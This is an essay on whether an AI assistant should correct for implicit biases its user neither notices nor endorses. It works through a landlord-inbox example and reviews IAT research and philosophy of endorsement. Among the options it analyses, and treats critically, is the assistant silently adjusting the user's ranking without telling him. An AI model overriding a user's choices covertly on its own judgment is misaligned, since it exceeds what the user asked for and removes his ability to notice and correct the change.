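# Should an AI correct for biases people neither notice nor endorse?

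## The question and the terms it needs

Implicit bias occurs when a person's group membership influences how someone else judges them, without the judge noticing. An AI assistant that learns from a user's past behaviour can pick up such a bias before the user knows about it. In the next task, the assistant must either carry the bias forward or interfere with it.

Suppose a man is letting a room in his flat, as he has several times before, and 200 people write to him. He asks an assistant with access to his old messages to sort the new ones so that he can read the most promising first. The assistant learns from his past replies to estimate how likely he is to answer each message, and the estimate depends partly on the applicant's name. In the past, he answered half of the applicants with local-sounding names and a third of those with foreign-sounding ones. He has never noticed this, and if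 anyone asks, he says names do not matter to him.

Should the assistant correct for it? A correction is a change an assistant makes to its output to offset a bias it attributes to the person it serves. That differs from debiasing, which is any attempt to reduce a bias in the person's mind or decisions. The assistant could correct this week's list without changing the man's bias.

### Five premises

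The case for correction is that people would not want such a bias if they could see it, so their assistant should not act on it for them. Stated in full, this argument needs five premises.

1. **Unnoticed.** The man does not know that names affect his replies.
2. **Unendorsed.** On reflection he would not accept the tendency as one to act on.
3. **Detectable in this person.** The assistant can establish from the available data that he has the bias, and not merely that people like him often do.
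4. **Improved by correction.** The adjusted list leads to a better result than the unadjusted one, by some standard that someone can state.
5. **Within the assistant's authority.** The assistant may make this change on his behalf.

Each of these can fail while the other four hold. He may know that he skips names he cannot pronounce, and dislike it in himself. He may never have noticed and, on hearing of it, say that he wants a flatmate who shares his first language, and stand by that. The applicants with foreign names may have written mostly in weeks when he had already found someone, so the pattern the assistant detected would reflect timing rather than bias. Correction may move people up the list only for him to turn them down at the viewing, so they lose an afternoon and gain nothing. Or the other four may hold, but he asked for a sorted inbox and would object to software that revises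 his choices.

The third premise is easy to overlook because discrimination in housing is well documented. J-PAL, a research network that works on poverty, summarises a study by Peter Christensen in which researchers sent 25,428 fictional inquiries to 8,476 online apartment listings in the United States. Property managers were significantly less likely to answer inquiries from Black or Hispanic names than from white ones. This is strong evidence about the market, but three inquiries per listing are too few to show that a particular property manager discriminated. The assistant has more than three messages from its user, but no experimenter wrote them to differ only in the name.

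All five premises are about the man. The applicants also have a stake, and an argument from fairness to them would not need the first two premises.

### What the assistant could do

A choice between correcting and not correcting leaves out most of the options. The assistant could adjust the ranking silently, moving messages from applicants with foreign names up by enough to offset the gap. The man would see a sorted list like any other. Silent correction depends fully on all five premises, because he has no chance to catch a mistake about his habits or his values.

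The assistant could make the same adjustment, say so in a line at the top of the list, and give him a way to undo it. If it has misjudged what he endorses, he can correct the mistake in a few seconds.

Or the AI could ask him before sorting anything. Asking changes the situation, because a man who has just read "you answer these applicants less often" now knows about the tendency and can endorse or reject it. His answer may describe the person he would like to be. The AI could ask more gently, without mentioning bias, by having him decide how much the moving date and the length of stay matter before he sees who is offering what. Project Implicit, the nonprofit that hosts the best-known test of implicit bias online, recommends in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that people who choose among candidates commit to their criteria in advance. According to the same page, people with gender biases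 tend to rely on whatever factor favours the male candidate, such as experience if he has more of it or a prestigious school if he went to one.

Hiding the names is different in kind because the assistant doesn't need to have learned anything about him. It removes names from the messages he reads and from the data it ranks by, and would do so for any user. Project Implicit also lists this option, but cautions that someone who wants a more diverse organisation needs the information that blinding removes. Blinding is also limited when the decision is about renting a room, because applicants mention their home town or first language and he eventually meets them in person.

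Finally, the assistant could report the pattern without changing the list. Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, in *Revealing Stereotypes*, tried something close to this with teachers in Italian middle schools. They told some teachers their score on a test of stereotypes about immigrants shortly before end-of-semester grading, and told the others shortly after. Teachers who learned their score before grading gave immigrant students higher grades relative to native students. The parallel is imperfect because those teachers did all the grading themselves, whereas the man has handed over the first cut, and the list he gets back would still contain the pattern.

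The remaining option is to sort by predicted reply and reproduce the pattern. This is also a choice, though it can look like doing nothing. Somebody decided that the assistant should rank messages by how likely he is to answer them rather than by how well they fit the advertisement, and somebody let names count as an input. The result also differs from his past behaviour. He used to answer one foreign-named applicant in three. Suppose the messages are otherwise alike, at least 20 of them carry local names, and he reads only the top 20. Sorting by predicted reply puts every local name above every foreign one, so he answers no foreign-named applicants. The argument for reproduction is that he really did make those past choices and the assistant has attributed no hidden values to him, but this option needs a defence like the others.

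### Where the idea comes from

Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, proposed that past experience shapes people's judgements of others in ways that introspection does not reveal. They added that people often make judgements they would regard as "nonoptimal" if they knew the source of the influence, and that this probably happens in hiring and admissions. This is an early form of the first two premises. They lacked a way to measure how individuals differ, and Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) offered the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for this purpose in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*.

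The IAT is an implicit measure, which infers an attitude or stereotype from performance, usually reaction times. An explicit measure is a questionnaire or rating in which people report their own attitude. The word "implicit" has caused confusion because some psychologists use it to mean that the test is indirect and others to mean that a mental process is automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend using it in the first sense, partly because researchers can agree much more easily on whether a test is indirect than on what is automatic. Ratliff and Smith (2024), in *The Implicit Association Test*, point out that people can predict their own scores at least somewhat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a wholly hidden attitude. They also describe the psychologist Jan De Houwer's proposal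 to treat implicit bias as behaviour that group cues influence without the person intending it, rather than as a hidden attitude.

So a bias is separate from a test score. The man letting the room may write biased replies even though he has never taken an IAT, and another landlord could score high and still answer everyone evenly. The assistant sees replies but never reaction times. The test still matters because much of the research on biases that people do not notice or do not accept has used it.

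### How the test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the method with a thought experiment. You see alternating faces and first names, and you say "hello" to anything male and "goodbye" to anything female, which is easy. Next, you must say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. You slow down or make mistakes, and the size of the slowdown indicates how strongly you associate the faces with the names.

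In the IAT, people press one of two keys instead of saying words aloud. Alesina and colleagues built a version that fits this example, using immigrant and native names (Fatima, Francesca) and school-related adjectives (smart, lazy). The table shows the standard sequence of seven blocks with those categories.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Native names | Immigrant names |
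| 2 | 20 | Positive adjectives | Negative adjectives |
| 3 | 20 | Native names and positive adjectives | Immigrant names and negative adjectives |
| 4 | 40 | As in block 3 | As in block 3 |
| 5 | 20 | Immigrant names | Native names |
| 6 | 20 | Immigrant names and positive adjectives | Native names and negative adjectives |
| 7 | 40 | As in block 6 | As in block 6 |

Only the combined blocks (3, 4, 6 and 7) count towards the score. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look easier.

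The usual scoring method comes from Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, who compared several candidates on large samples from a public website. The scorer discards any response slower than 10 seconds, and discards the whole person if more than a tenth of the responses took less than 300 milliseconds. Someone that fast is usually hitting keys without much regard for the words. For each error the scorer substitutes the average time of correct responses in that block plus 600 milliseconds. Then, with M for the average time in a block and SD for the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the times in a pair of blocks taken together:

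D = ½ × [(M6 − M3) / SD3,6 + (M7 − M4) / SD4,7]

Say a participant averages 820 milliseconds in block 3 and 940 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 120 / 300 = 0.40. In blocks 4 and 7 the averages are 750 and 840 and the standard deviation is 250, which gives 90 / 250 = 0.36. The D score is the average of the two, 0.38. *DscoreApp* (Epifania, Anselmi and Robusto, 2020) lists the conventional cut-offs: 0.15 for a slight effect, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. This participant's lag of about a tenth of a second per item therefore counts as a "moderate" preference for native names.

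Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow people from looking more biased than they are. Someone who takes twice as long over everything, with twice the spread, will show twice the lag in milliseconds but get the same D. The older scoring method didn't make this adjustment, and slow responders tended to get extreme scores.

Researchers disagree about whether a score of zero means no preference. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues report a challenge from Blanton and others, who argued in 2015 that the neutral point on race IATs is about half a standard deviation above zero. On that view, the test overstates the share of people who prefer white to Black people by about 30 percent. The reply draws on 36 studies with 9,808 respondents, whose results fit a neutral point almost exactly at zero. The fit is good, but it relies on a theory of how associations balance one another that Greenwald helped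 to devise, and a critic who rejects the theory need not accept the conclusion.

### Correlation and share of variance

Almost every dispute about these scores is about correlations. A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measurements go together across a group of people. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, everyone's pair of values falls on one rising straight line. At 0, a straight line through the data doesn't help predict one value from the other.

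Variance is the average squared distance of people's values from the group's mean. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one measurement that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The meta-analysis *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a later paper in the series that began with the scoring method, pooled 122 research reports and found an average r of .274 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement and bodily response. The square of .274 is about .075, or 7.5 percent of the variance. For explicit measures the average r was .361, or about 13 percent of the variance. Later researchers have disputed how much IAT scores predict, but the figures still illustrate the arithmetic.

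To see how much 7.5 percent is, imagine many landlords who differ in how unevenly they answer foreign and local names, and suppose this unevenness correlates with their IAT scores at r = .274. Guessing each landlord's unevenness from the scores would produce errors only about 4 percent smaller than guessing the average every time. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 landlords in the upper half on the test would also be in the upper half for uneven replies, compared with 50 by chance. That is only slightly better than chance for judging one landlord, but over thousands of landlords it adds up to many unanswered messages. Project Implicit similarly says that a single IAT is unlikely to predict well what one person does on one occasion, but that scores can predict behaviour in the aggregate.

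When the same people take the same test twice, the correlation between their two scores is already a share of variance and should not be squared. Each score reflects something lasting about the person plus whatever was peculiar to that day. The peculiarities of different days are unrelated, so only the lasting part can make the two scores agree. Greenwald and colleagues report that this correlation averages .50 for the IAT across 58 studies, so about half of the variance in a single sitting reflects something stable. They consider that adequate for comparing groups but not for diagnosing an individual from one sitting, although averaging eight sittings over two years raised the figure to .89 in one data set. With a correlation of .50, people who score well above the average on Monday will, on average, be only half as far above it on Friday.

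## What it means not to notice a bias

The man letting the room could be unaware of his bias in one sense and aware of it in another. *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* (Gawronski, 2019) separates three things a person may fail to notice: that they have an association, where it came from, and how it affects a particular judgement.

Suppose the man knows that foreign-sounding names make him slightly wary, and that this began when a tenant with such a name left owing him two months' rent. He might still be sure that the wariness doesn't affect whom he answers, since he reads every message and answers the good ones. He knows about the association and its origin but not about its effect. Or suppose he feels nothing in particular when he reads a foreign name, but a friend looks through his inbox and tells him that he mostly answers people with local names. He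 then knows about the effect but not what caused it.

The first premise is about whether the man knows how names affect his replies, because the assistant learns from those replies. Not knowing where the bias came from matters much less, because such ignorance is so common. Gawronski points out that people often know they like something without knowing why, and that this is as true of the likes they report on questionnaires as of those that implicit measures detect. The man probably can't say why he prefers quiet flatmates either, and that is no reason to correct for the preference.

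But most of the research is about the association. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, reviewed claims that people are unaware of their attitudes, of what causes them, or of how they affect behavior. They found that strong evidence for all three claims was "surprisingly scarce."

### Forecasting one's own score

IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about the same groups on questionnaires. The correlation could be low because people don't know they have the attitudes the test reveals, as many psychologists used to think, or because they know and prefer not to say. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, report that the correlation tends to be quite large among people who care little about controlling prejudiced reactions, and close to zero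 among those who care a lot. Random error in the test also lowers the correlation.

In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants looked at pictures of two groups and predicted, on a seven-point scale, which group the test would show they favoured and by how much. They did this for five pairs (Black and white people, Asian and white people, Latino and white people, celebrities and ordinary people, children and adults) and then took all five tests. The median correlation between a participant's five predictions and five scores was about .65. People who had never taken an IAT also predicted well, and it made no difference whether the researchers called the test a measure of "true beliefs" or of "cultural associations".

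A high correlation within one person means that she got the order and spacing of her own scores roughly right, but not that she knows how biased she is compared with anyone else. Two people could take three of the tests and both forecast 4, 5 and 6 on the seven-point scale, while one gets D scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the other gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Each would have a correlation of 1, yet nobody could tell from the forecasts which of them has the stronger preferences. Something similar happened with real participants, who were convinced that all their biases were mild, and milder than other people's. The correlations across participants were lower than those within each person. In *Awareness and Calibration*, Goedderz and Hahn (2024) use "awareness" for knowing the relative sizes of one's own biases and "calibration" for knowing how they compare with other people's.

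The man may also misjudge the size of his bias. He may sense that he warms to some names more than others but think the difference is tiny. If the assistant tells him that he answers half of one group and a third of the other, the size of the gap could astonish him even though he knew its direction.

Gawronski suggests that many visitors to the Project Implicit website are surprised by their IAT results because the site attaches words like "strong preference" to reactions they would have called mild. Ratliff and Smith disagree. They point out that participants in their studies had rated themselves on the same scale the feedback used, and became defensive even when the feedback was only "slight". Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, in *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, answer that two people can use the same word for reactions of different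 sizes. Gawronski also has students attempt a flowers-and-insects IAT together in class, and they are generally surprised by how hard it is, although they presumably knew that they preferred flowers. Since surprise can have causes other than ignorance of a bias, a user's surprise when his assistant tells him about one would be weak evidence that he hadn't known about it.

The forecasting result has replicated, though accuracy varies with who takes part and where. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 exact replications that Hahn had run or closely supervised. Participants predicted the pattern of their scores in all 17, with an average within-person correlation of .56 after a statistical correction. The correlation was .61 in the laboratory versus .37 online, and .60 among students versus .36 among the general public. A landlord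 reading messages at home is more like the online participants than like students in a laboratory.

### Insight or guesswork

A person can make an accurate forecast without looking inward. Anyone who knows that their society tends to favour white people over Black people, and that most people like children, could put several of the five tests in a sensible order.

*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested whether people who forecast their own biases are only reciting common stereotypes. The researchers asked 86 people, nearly all students, to forecast their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes, such as mathematics versus language and career versus family. The average correlation between forecasts and scores was .63. Shared knowledge accounted for part of it, but people's own forecasts matched their scores better than the forecasts of randomly chosen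 other participants did. There would have been no such difference if everyone had been reciting the same stereotypes.

Goedderz and Hahn then chose a subject on which people have less of a common view to repeat. They asked 105 students in Cologne to predict their own results on five tests comparing plain bread with rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastry. The students predicted the pattern of their results about as accurately as 359 people tested by the same laboratory had predicted theirs for social groups. They were also better calibrated, readily predicting a moderate or strong preference for a pastry where people with similar scores on the social-group tests predicted a mild one.

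People know what they like to eat, though, and could have worked out their scores from that. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, tried to prevent this by creating new attitudes in the experiment, pushing the explicit attitude in one direction and the implicit attitude in the other. Participants who could sense the implicit attitude should still have forecast it correctly, while those who inferred it from their explicit attitude should have guessed wrong. Across four studies with 4,448 participants, the forecasts were either unrelated to the scores or accurate only for people whose two attitudes agreed.

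*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 participants. On average, forecasts followed the explicit attitude, which was the wrong direction. At the individual level, the standardised coefficient linking forecast to score (similar to a correlation) was .38 for people whose attitudes agreed and .11 for those whose attitudes diverged.

These experiments are good evidence that inference can produce accurate forecasts, but weaker evidence that accurate forecasts always come from inference. A newly created attitude may cause a reaction too faint to feel, whereas people have had years to notice how they react to familiar groups. In the gender study, forecasts also predicted the scores far better than stated beliefs did when both were in the same model (.60 against .07), which is hard to explain if people were only restating their beliefs.

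The philosopher Jules Holroyd has proposed that people infer their implicit attitudes by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants made their predictions before taking the test, and nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet. This objection seems hasty, because the participants had already seen themselves react to these groups many times in ordinary life.

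The man says names do not matter to him. If he means it but has the association anyway, his explicit and implicit attitudes diverge, and people predict their IAT scores least accurately when that happens. Even if he could predict his score perfectly, he would only know how he reacts to names, and he could still be wrong about how that reaction affects his replies.

### From awareness to acknowledgement

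A person can sense a reaction and still not count it as a bias. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski (2019) ran six studies on what leads people to acknowledge such reactions as biases. In the first three, participants who predicted their Implicit Association Test (IAT) reactions to pictures of minority groups later reported more bias on ordinary questionnaires, and their answers corresponded more closely to their IAT scores. In the last three, participants who made predictions were more willing to call themselves racially biased. Predicting had these effects even on participants who never took the test, but taking the test and getting feedback had inconsistent effects.

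In the fourth study, forecasting increased acknowledgement only among people with a strong goal of being unprejudiced. In the sixth, simply telling participants to pay attention to their spontaneous reactions to minority group members worked as well as forecasting.

An assistant could do this without a reaction-time test by asking the man, before he opens his messages, to notice his first reaction to each name. If he cares about treating applicants evenly, he may well recognise a bias he would have denied that morning. But the studies measured what people said about themselves, so they don't show whether he would then answer more applicants with foreign names.

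### A definition based on behaviour

Gawronski and colleagues argued in a 2022 article that psychologists had spent 25 years studying test scores when they meant to study implicit bias. They define implicit bias as an unconscious effect of social category cues on behaviour. A cue is anything that signals membership of a group, such as a name or skin colour. To show that someone acted with implicit bias, a researcher must show that the cue changed what the person did and that the person was unaware of this effect.

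Bias on an implicit measure meets the first condition but usually fails the second. People taking an IAT quickly notice that they slow down and make mistakes in one of the pairings, so they are aware that the groups affect their responses. IAT scores also aren't tied specifically to behaviour that people are unaware of. Gawronski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which scores were related to biased behaviour equally strongly whether or not people knew about the bias.

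Under this definition, as in De Houwer's proposal, the man's uneven replies are his bias. It would be circular to say that an implicit bias causes those replies when they are the only evidence for it.

The journal published 11 commentaries on the article, and nine agreed that researchers should not equate implicit bias, meaning unconscious bias, with bias on implicit measures. There were several objections to other parts of the proposal, including one from Dovidio and Kunst, who wanted to call an effect a bias only when it is unfair. Gawronski and colleagues replied that what counts as bias would then depend on each researcher's values. They prefer to establish the effect first and judge it separately, because some effects of group cues are welcome, such as giving different directions to a person in a wheelchair. This approach suits the assistant's case, because the man might not have noticed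 a tendency and might still approve of it.

Krajbich suspected that the forecasting task itself makes people aware of biases they had not noticed. Ratliff and Smith made the related point that people may be unaware of a bias whenever they aren't paying attention to it. Gawronski and colleagues answered that by this standard a person's liking for their best friend is unconscious whenever they are thinking about something else. They are right that this stretches the word "unconscious", but attention still matters in practice. The man might readily admit his wariness if asked on Sunday, then not think of it on Monday night while answering 40 messages. He counts as aware, but his replies are as uneven as if he weren't. But a reminder on Monday might be enough to help him, which weakens the case for correcting his list silently.

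Other commentators, such as Ratliff and Smith in their essay on the IAT, prefer to define implicit bias as unintentional. Gawronski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experiments on weapons. Payne and others (2005) showed participants a Black or a white face, then very briefly a gun or a harmless object, and asked which object it was. In this task, people mistake harmless objects for guns more often after a Black face. But when participants could correct their answers, without seeing the object again, they almost always did. They had apparently seen the object properly and pressed the wrong key. Correll and others (2015) used pictures of whole people against realistic backgrounds and asked participants whether to shoot. A strong racial bias remained even after participants had a chance to correct their answers, which suggests that race had affected what they thought they saw.

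The man could make either kind of mistake. He might skip a foreign name by reflex, and would go back to it if he paused for a moment. Or the name might make the same message seem vaguer or less reliable to him, and he could think it over for an hour without finding anything to correct. Corneille and Bena (2022), in *The "Implicit Bias" Wording Is a Relic*, propose dropping the word "implicit", partly because it blurs distinctions like this one. In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues agree that researchers should say "unconscious" or "unintentional", whichever they mean.

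### How single choices hide a pattern

An experiment by Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) produced the shifting criteria that Project Implicit warns about. Participants choosing between a man and a woman for a job preferred the man both when he had more work experience and less education than the woman, and when he had more education and less experience. Each time, they cited the qualification he had more of. Someone who sees only one pair of candidates has a respectable reason for choosing the man. One can tell that the reason is arbitrary only by comparing the two versions, because the preference stays the same while the justification changes.

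Gawronski and colleagues call this biased weighting. A related process is biased interpretation, in which the same information seems to mean something different depending on whom it is about. Both could let the man explain each of his decisions without mentioning names. He can sincerely say that an applicant was too brief, too chatty, or wanted to move in too early, even if he forgives the same faults in people with local names. Feeling objective doesn't protect against bias. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that people who saw themselves as more objective showed more bias when hiring. When Uhlmann and others repeated that work years later with a large sample, participants again adjusted their criteria to fit a preference, but this time the bias was against male candidates. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume which group its user favors.

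The bias is also hard to notice because it changes only a minority of the man's decisions. Suppose 30 applicants with foreign-sounding names have written to him over the years and he answered 10, when he would have answered 15 at the rate he answers local names. If the messages were otherwise alike and a foreign name never helped anyone, then names account for 5 of the 20 messages he left unanswered. He would have passed over the other 15 anyway. So if he picks one of these unanswered messages and asks himself honestly whether the name decided it, the right answer is no three times out of four. He can also remember 10 people with foreign names whom he did answer.

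Counting his replies would not help much over a short period. If 12 people with local names and 12 with foreign names write to him about a letting, and he decides on each message independently at his usual rates, there is about a one in four chance that he will answer at least as many applicants with foreign names as with local ones. The pattern becomes visible only when someone combines several lettings, which the assistant does automatically but he has no reason to do.

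### What would show that he is unaware

The man says that names don't matter to him, but the assistant's records contain a pattern he has never counted, which suggests that they do. He may be unaware of the effect, or he may be aware of it and unwilling to admit it. The assistant can't tell which from its records.

Before showing him any figures, the assistant could ask him to estimate how many of those 30 applicants he answered. It should ask for a number, since people mean different things by "slightly less often". If he says 10, and also that he'd have answered more of them under local names, he is clearly aware. If he says 15, he might be unaware, but he might also have forgotten or be giving a flattering answer. Gawronski and colleagues point out that an accurate report is good evidence of awareness, but an inaccurate one is not enough to establish unawareness.

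They suggest ruling out the other explanations. If someone badly wants to avoid a bias and can control what they do, but the bias persists, they probably don't see it. Gawronski and two co-authors had used this reasoning in a 2003 study. Participants judged ambiguous behaviour more harshly when it came from a member of another group. Those with higher IAT scores tended to show this bias more strongly, even if they were highly motivated to control prejudiced reactions. Gawronski now considers this rather weak evidence. The implicit measure recorded reactions to faces, while the explicit one asked for opinions about cultural differences, so the two differed in content as well as in whether participants had to report their attitude.

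The man has time to think about each message, so he can control his replies. His motivation is harder to establish, because people can say they want to be fair without wanting it very much. One commentary on the 2022 article recommends making the possible influence of the cue more obvious and seeing whether behaviour changes. The assistant could remind him in some weeks, but not others, that names can affect who gets a reply. If the gap closed in the weeks with a reminder, this would suggest that he had been unaware of the effect, or at least inattentive to it, and wanted to avoid it. If the gap stayed the same, he might not mind it, or might be reading the messages differently in a way that a reminder can't fix. The assistant would need many messages to tell a real change from chance, and the man might keep thinking about names in the weeks without a reminder.

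## What it means not to endorse a bias

To endorse a bias is to accept it, on reflection, as one to act on. The man letting the room has not noticed his bias, but he might endorse it if he learned of it, since people sometimes discover a habit they never knew they had and are content with it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what this reflection consists of, and can reach different conclusions about the same person.

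### Wants about one's own wants

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people are distinctive in having desires about their own desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and wants the desire to stay off it to be his will. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he does not endorse.

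On this account, the man rejects his wariness of foreign names if he wants it not to determine whom he answers, even if he doesn't want the wariness itself to go away. But it isn't obvious why a desire about one of his own attitudes should count as his real view. His wish to be fair-minded may come from the same upbringing as his wariness, and he may have given it just as little thought.

The account also fits the addict better than it fits the man. The addict knows he is reaching for the drug, but the man has never noticed himself skipping a name, so he has no wish about it either way. This is usually the case when a bias is unnoticed. If an assistant assumes he has rejected a tendency he has never considered, it is making that decision for him.

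Sometimes a person has never considered a particular bias but holds a general rule that covers it. A vegetarian who eats a sweet without knowing that it contains gelatine may never have considered gelatine, but her rule against eating animals seems to cover it. A friend who quietly offers her a different sweet is acting on a rule she already holds. But some vegetarians decide to accept gelatine when they learn about it. Similarly, the man's belief that names do not matter, if sincere, covers a tendency he doesn't know about, unless he would narrow the belief on seeing what it covers. A landlord who has never thought about fairness between applicants has no general rule that could cover such a tendency.

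### What a better-informed self would advise

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in the 1980s that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and made no errors in reasoning. This imagined self, often called an ideal adviser, says what the actual person should want, which can differ from what the adviser would want in the adviser's own position. For example, an adviser who already knew everything about the applicants would not need viewings, but he would tell the real landlord to hold them. Railton was writing about what is good for a person, so using the adviser to test endorsement goes slightly beyond his idea.

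The adviser is useful for judging unnoticed biases because the man need not have thought about them himself. The adviser already knows about the gap in the man's replies. If the man's wariness began with one tenant who left owing rent, the adviser also knows how little that tenant reveals about the next 30 applicants.

Nobody can consult him, so the assistant has to guess what he would say, and its guess may reflect its developers' idea of a sensible person more than anything about this man. Information doesn't guarantee decency either. A landlord who simply dislikes foreigners might know every relevant fact about them and still dislike them.

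### What a person decides without hurry

A more modest test is what the man decides when he has time and pays attention. Its great advantage is that the assistant can sometimes observe these decisions, for instance by comparing replies he wrote in a hurry at midnight with those he wrote on a free Sunday.

But people make even unhurried choices in a particular mood and setting. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier, than after lunch. The experiment doesn't settle which choice is right. Even the choice after lunch could be mistaken, because someone who has just eaten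 may underrate how much he will want a Mars bar next Thursday at five.

In another experiment, students put a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when they were selling it and $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but it is hard to say which value is the mistake. More time to think would not obviously help and might even hurt, since someone with an hour to spare can find more faults in a message they were already inclined to skip.

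### Behaviour and "normative preferences"

Economists have traditionally inferred what people prefer from what they choose, which they call revealed preferences. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argued that algorithm designers make the same inference and are often wrong, because what people do can differ from their normative preferences, meaning what they would rationally prefer.

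One reason people's behaviour can differ from what they endorse is that they decide quickly, by habit and association. Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm revealed a gender bias that people hadn't noticed when looking at those decisions one at a time. Behaviour also depends on context. Employees save more for retirement when the money comes from future raises than from present income. An algorithm trained only on data from the first arrangement would infer that people like to save, and one trained only on data from the second would infer that they don't. People also have conflicting motives, and they tend to act on whichever is most rewarding at the moment. Netflix users, for example, fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones.

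The Amazon case is closest to the man's inbox, but it shows only that a bias went unnoticed, not whether the people who made those hiring decisions would have rejected it. The watch lists show a conflict but not which side the viewers endorse, because a tired person who watches a silly comedy may not regret it. The best evidence for the claim is a study in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the participants used Facebook 22 percent less and reported greater well-being. They had tried the alternative and, to some extent, kept to it. The man could similarly answer messages with the names hidden for one letting, then decide whether to continue.

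Morewedge and colleagues recommend comparing what people do with what they say, rather than relying only on what they say, since people often can't explain their intuitive choices. They also recommend giving more weight to deliberate behaviour. In an audit they cite, a Facebook algorithm trained on what users read in their newsfeeds showed more bias against out-groups than one trained on whom they had befriended. The problem also affects assistants that adapt to one user. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) do not claim that such adaptation gives users what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system learns from implicit signals.

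### Whether there is a tidy self underneath

Infante and colleagues object to looking for rational preferences beneath people's mistakes, a practice they call preference purification. An economist treats inconsistent choices as errors, then tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. They argue that this assumes a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences is trapped inside each of us, behind a shell of faulty psychology. They add that economists explain the faults at length but never explain how the inner agent comes by its preferences.

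They illustrate this with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is nearer the front. An imagined SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so he may be unable to rank the two options even with perfect reasoning. He still feels drawn to whichever is nearer the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's errors therefore need not reveal a hidden preference for either.

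The man's choices can be like this. He might know everything about two applicants, a quiet student who would stay for six months and a nurse on night shifts who would stay for two years, and still be unable to rank them, so the familiar name decides. Neither choice would be a mistake. But unlike Joe, the man believes that names do not matter. A perfectly attentive version of him would notice that the close calls keep going to people with local names, and see that this conflicts with his belief even if each reply was reasonable. So the objection is strong against an assistant that claims to know which applicant he really prefers, but weaker against one that claims only that he would reject the pattern.

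Even then, a conflict doesn't determine its own solution. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discovered one in himself when he considered a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Write u for the value he places on a prize. By the rules of his own theory, his first preference implies

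0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

and his second implies the reverse. Savage thought it over, decided that the second preference was an error and changed it. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the uniquely correct way out. Likewise, when the man learns that his replies conflict with his belief about names, he could change his replies or give up the belief. Whichever he does will be partly a new decision, and the assistant can't claim that it was there all along.

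Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff for the same quantity has made a mistake, because price ranks the options independently of anyone's judgement. The man could supply a similar ranking himself. If he says he wants whoever can stay longest, then chooses an applicant who can stay six months over an otherwise identical one who can stay two years, he has made a mistake by his own standard.

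They also accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor may need to turn these answers into a consistent set of values, without pretending that the patient held those values all along. An assistant that sorts messages also has to turn inconsistent behaviour into a ranking. But it then has no grounds for telling the man that the ranking reflects his true self, and unlike the patient, he can answer questions.

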